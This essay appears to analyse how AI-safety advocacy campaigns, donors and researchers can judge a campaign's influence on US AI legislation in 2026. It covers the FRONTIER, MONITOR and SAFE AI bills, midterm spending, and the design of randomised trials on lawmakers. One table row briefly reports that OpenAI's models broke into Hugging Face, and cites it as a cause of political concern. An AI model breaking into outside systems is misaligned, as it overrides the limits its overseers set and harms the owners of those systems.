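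PauseAI has listed what it considers the strongest objections to its work: public opinion may have little influence on decisions about AI, a movement may take too long to build, it may become hostile to all AI or split along party lines, and a pause may be unachievable. Another worry, which garrison discusses, is that a donor who funds partisan groups will alienate the other party. garrison replies that corporations often give to both parties, so few groups turn down money because the donor also funds their opponents, unless that donor is as famous for partisanship as George Soros or Charles Koch. PauseAI and garrison both want donors to give more, so neither can be relied on to present the best reasons for refusing.

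Donors may also have a financial stake in the AI industry. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies. Much of the money for AI safety depends on those companies' success. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the fortunes of two established funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also heavily exposed to AI.

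A campaign for a pause is therefore asking some donors to pay for a policy that could make them much poorer. That is a good reason to ask how these donors make decisions, but it doesn't prove that self-interest explains their decisions. Campaigners also risk losing their funding just as they succeed. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if the industry had crashed. But campaigners would still need people to defend a new treaty, so a few thousand small donors would be useful insurance.

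### From emails sent to risk reduced

A campaign's results form a chain, and each link is harder to measure than the one before.

| Stage | What to count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Emails, calls, and the number of different people who took part | Whether anyone in the office paid attention |
| Response | Replies, meetings, signatures | Whether the lawmaker will do anything difficult |
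| Policy | Bills, votes, regulations, changes in what companies do | Whether the rule works, and whether it would have come anyway |
| Effect on risk | The change in the chance of a disaster | Nobody can observe this directly |

An open letter that PauseAI UK published in August 2025 got further than most campaigns do towards changing a company's behaviour. More than 60 British politicians signed it, criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The TIME article that broke the story established that the British government's AI Security Institute had not had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

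The letter is a good example of a narrow demand, and Google later met it. But Google may already have planned to do so, or may have been reacting to the press coverage or private complaints from officials. Even if the letter was decisive, early access reduces risk only if the testers find a serious problem and Google fixes it before release.

Before the AI summit in India, twelve chapters took part in PauseAI's first international campaign of 2026, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. PauseAI's new software lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute, and it gave the organisation its first real figures on participation. Those figures are an improvement, but they don't measure the campaign's effect on lawmakers. A tool that makes emailing easier will raise the number of emails even if that effect stays the same or falls.

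A campaign can do very well on activity and response without reducing the risk. Suppose an American group's members send 5,000 emails, hold 30 meetings and win 12 cosponsors for a bill, which passes its committee but never gets a vote in the House. This happens often. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A law that passed but exempted the models companies use internally could also leave the risk unchanged.

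Some donors try to estimate the last stage anyway, with a calculation like this:

*reduction in risk = rise in the chance that the law passes × fall in risk if it passes*

If a $1 million campaign makes a law one percentage point more likely to pass, and the law would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, the campaign reduces the risk by 1 in 5,000. That would be an extraordinary return. A sceptic who thinks both numbers are ten times too high will get 1 in 500,000. No experiment can settle the disagreement, because both estimates are mostly guesses. The calculation is still useful because a group has to state what it thinks the law would do. If the law would increase the risk, a more effective campaign does more damage.

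### Who can take credit for American politics in 2026

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

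By 4 December there were three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
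| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for developers, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. On 16 September, the grassroots group Humans in Control had joined a long list of organisations in urging Senate leaders to set binding standards, require independent audits and let states go further. A fundraiser could cite that letter and the bills to claim a victory for the campaign.

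The letter itself suggests other causes, since its signatories cited that summer's AI incidents and several whistleblowers to justify their demands. Senators were also already under pressure. The day before, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

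| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Why it isn't the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the mood in Congress had changed by September | Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June |
| Warnings from laboratory staff | Jacob Coxon's resignation in September brought campaigners a surge of recruits | The original FRONTIER Act came before it |
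| Electricity bills | Voters approved dozens of local restrictions on data centres | The three proposals are about dangerous models |
| Fear for jobs | Messages about jobs did best when researchers tested them | The same proposals do little about jobs |
| The election | Democrats won both houses of Congress in November | Hawley and Blumenthal were already working together |
| Citizen campaigns | The December proposals resemble what the groups asked for | Professional lobbyists asked for the same things |

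The change on state laws may have come about because Trahan had much less need to compromise with Republicans after the election. Obernolte co-led the first version of the FRONTIER Act but is not formally on the revised one, although Trahan says they are still talking. Citizens could still have influenced her choices, but finding out would require asking her or her staff.

### What the midterms show

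Campaigners can count votes, but accounts of the midterms differ on how much AI influenced them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who listed discontent over AI alongside high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption.

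There is some evidence against Hashim's view. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a lifelong Democrat can sincerely call AI a major factor and still vote Democrat as usual. The question also combined AI with data centres, so voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about extinction could give the same answer.

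By 6 November, political funds favouring AI safety and populist funds had together spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from their pro-industry opponents, according to Gage. This was surprising because the industry's main fund, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that the fund had received no new donations in the previous quarter. It then lost the only competitive race it had entered, in South Carolina.

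Two of the funds that wanted tougher rules, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed eleven candidates between them, and all eleven lost. This is weaker evidence of the funds' effect if those candidates were likely to lose anyway. If each had an even chance, all eleven would lose by luck only once in about 2,000 elections. If each already had an 80% chance of losing, it would happen about one time in twelve. Races also tend to go the same way in a landslide, which makes eleven losses even more likely.

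The funds' results also reveal little about what volunteers can achieve, because super PACs mostly buy advertising with large donations, while volunteers write letters. Local campaigns against data centres are a better example of what residents can achieve. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against the industry. But those voters had a specific building to object to and the power to stop it, which campaigners on superintelligence lack.

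The elections could still matter a great deal for campaigners who did nothing to influence the result. Hashim expects Congress to pass, in early 2027, a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, partly because lawmakers will be less afraid of the industry's money. If that happens, every group in the field will be able to point to a law that followed its campaign. A group that wants to know its own contribution should write down now which lawmakers it expects to win over and which it expects to support the bill anyway.

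### How to run a randomised trial

A trial would give more convincing evidence of a campaign's effect. Researchers would randomly choose half of a list of lawmakers and ask constituents to contact only that half. If more lawmakers in that half later supported the bill, the contact would probably be the reason, because other influences, such as incidents, warnings and electricity prices, would affect both halves alike.

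The difficulty is that few lawmakers support strong AI rules to begin with, and a small rise is hard to tell from luck. Researchers can calculate how many lawmakers they need in each group with this formula:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ is the share who would support the bill without contact, and p₂ is the share who would support it after contact. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if contact has no effect. Using 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power).

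Suppose contact raises support from 5% to 10%. The part in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the difference squared is 0.0025. Each group therefore needs 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 lawmakers. That makes about 860 in total, but the House has only 435 members and the Senate 100.

A larger effect is much easier to detect. If contact raised support from 5% to 15%, the trial would need about 140 members in each group, and the House has enough members for that. But a ten-point effect on a controversial bill would be very large. A trial using every member of the House could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 13%, but would probably miss a smaller one. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that writing to Congress doesn't work.

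State legislators are a better sample because there are more than 7,000 of them. Their districts are smaller, so five or ten letters stand out, and several states may consider similar AI bills in the same year. However, as with the earlier field experiments on contact from constituents, the result may not carry over to Congress.

A trial could work like this:

1. The group chooses one outcome, such as cosponsoring the bill within 60 days, and publishes its plan before it starts.
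2. It finds at least five willing constituents in each of 860 districts.
3. It pairs legislators by state, chamber and party, then tosses a coin to decide which one of each pair to contact.
4. Constituents in the chosen districts write or phone during the same week. The others wait until the trial is over.
5. Someone who doesn't know which legislators the group contacted records who supported the bill.
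6. The group compares everyone in the first half with everyone in the second, including legislators whose constituents forgot to write.

The second step is the hardest, since it requires 4,300 volunteers and half of them will have to do nothing for two months. The group needs volunteers in the waiting districts too, because comparing districts that have volunteers with districts that have none would mean comparing places that already cared about AI with places that didn't.

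A trial can also fail if volunteers forget to contact their legislators. If only half of the chosen legislators are contacted, a true effect of five percentage points averages out to 2.5 across the whole group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% takes about 1,470 legislators in each group. For most campaigns, a reminder call to every volunteer would cost far less than finding another 2,000 districts.

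### How spillover distorts the result

Legislators talk to each other, so a trial that sends letters to half of them and compares the two halves can underestimate the letters' effect. Suppose the letters raise support from 5% to 10% among the legislators who get them, and those legislators then persuade some of their colleagues, raising support in the other half from 5% to 8%. The trial would show a difference of two points, although the letters raised support by five points in one half and three in the other.

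Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If a bill's sponsor wants only a few more names and stops asking once she has them, legislators in the contacted half may sign early and take places that legislators in the other half would have filled. Part of the gap between the halves would then come from the order of signing.

Researchers can reduce the problem by randomly assigning whole legislatures, so that colleagues are all in the same group. But legislators in one state share the same news, governor and party leaders, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred from different states. If 5% of the variation in support is between states, and the group contacts 100 legislators in each, the trial needs about six times as many legislators as one that assigns them individually. Detecting a rise in support from 5% to 10% would then take 26 legislatures in each group, or 52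 in total, which is more than the 50 states can provide.

A compromise is to vary the share of legislators contacted, perhaps a quarter in some states and three-quarters in others. If legislators who got no letters are more supportive in the states with more contact, researchers have found spillover and can estimate its size. No local group could run such a trial alone, but several national organisations could share the work. The trial would be a good use of a donor's money, because a clear result in either direction would help every group decide how to spend its volunteers' time.

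### When a campaign does harm

Most of these measures assume that the worst a campaign can do is waste money. It can also make good policy less likely.

A clumsy campaign can cause a backlash among people whose support it needs. An aide who has to answer 2,000 identical emails about a bill his boss already supports may be less friendly at the next meeting. A campaign that starts to win may also prompt opposing companies to spend more on lobbying. A group can watch for backlash by recording hostile replies and withdrawn support as carefully as new signatures. Organisers seldom publish figures on backlash, but a donor can ask for them.

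Polarisation would be more serious. Hashim estimated that the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats, in which case they would need four Republicans to pass most laws. President Trump would also have to sign them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far, and a campaign that made AI safety look like a purely Democratic cause could lose the Republican votes it needs.

garrison thinks this fear is exaggerated when a policy is popular. When Senator Sanders opposed Flock surveillance cameras, for example, many right-wing users of social media said that they disliked him but agreed. Criticism of President Biden's unpopular border policy came mainly from Republicans, and it did not make him want a looser border. These examples are suggestive, but they are also easy to pick. Climate change is a troubling exception, because Americans became more divided by party as the issue became more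 prominent. garrison also favours funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, which seems sensible whichever view is correct.

A weak law is the hardest danger to see because it looks like success. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. He argued that the bill could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and could forestall stronger regulation. Once Congress has passed something called an AI safety law, busy lawmakers may consider the matter closed. If the law also overrides state rules, it removes existing protections.

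Even a strong law can take effect too late. The draft SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the government emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028.

But refusing every compromise is risky too. Newsroom America reports Newton's warning that Congress argued about social media for years after 2016 and never passed meaningful regulation, leaving the matter mostly to judges and juries. A modest law that creates a regulator with its own experts could be a foundation for a stronger law, provided it leaves room for one.

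A group should therefore decide before negotiations begin which terms would make it oppose a bill it had campaigned for. It might refuse to support any bill that overrides stronger state laws or takes away an existing power to stop a release. It should tell its members these terms early, because volunteers who have spent a year asking for a law will find it hard to ask lawmakers to vote against one in the last week.
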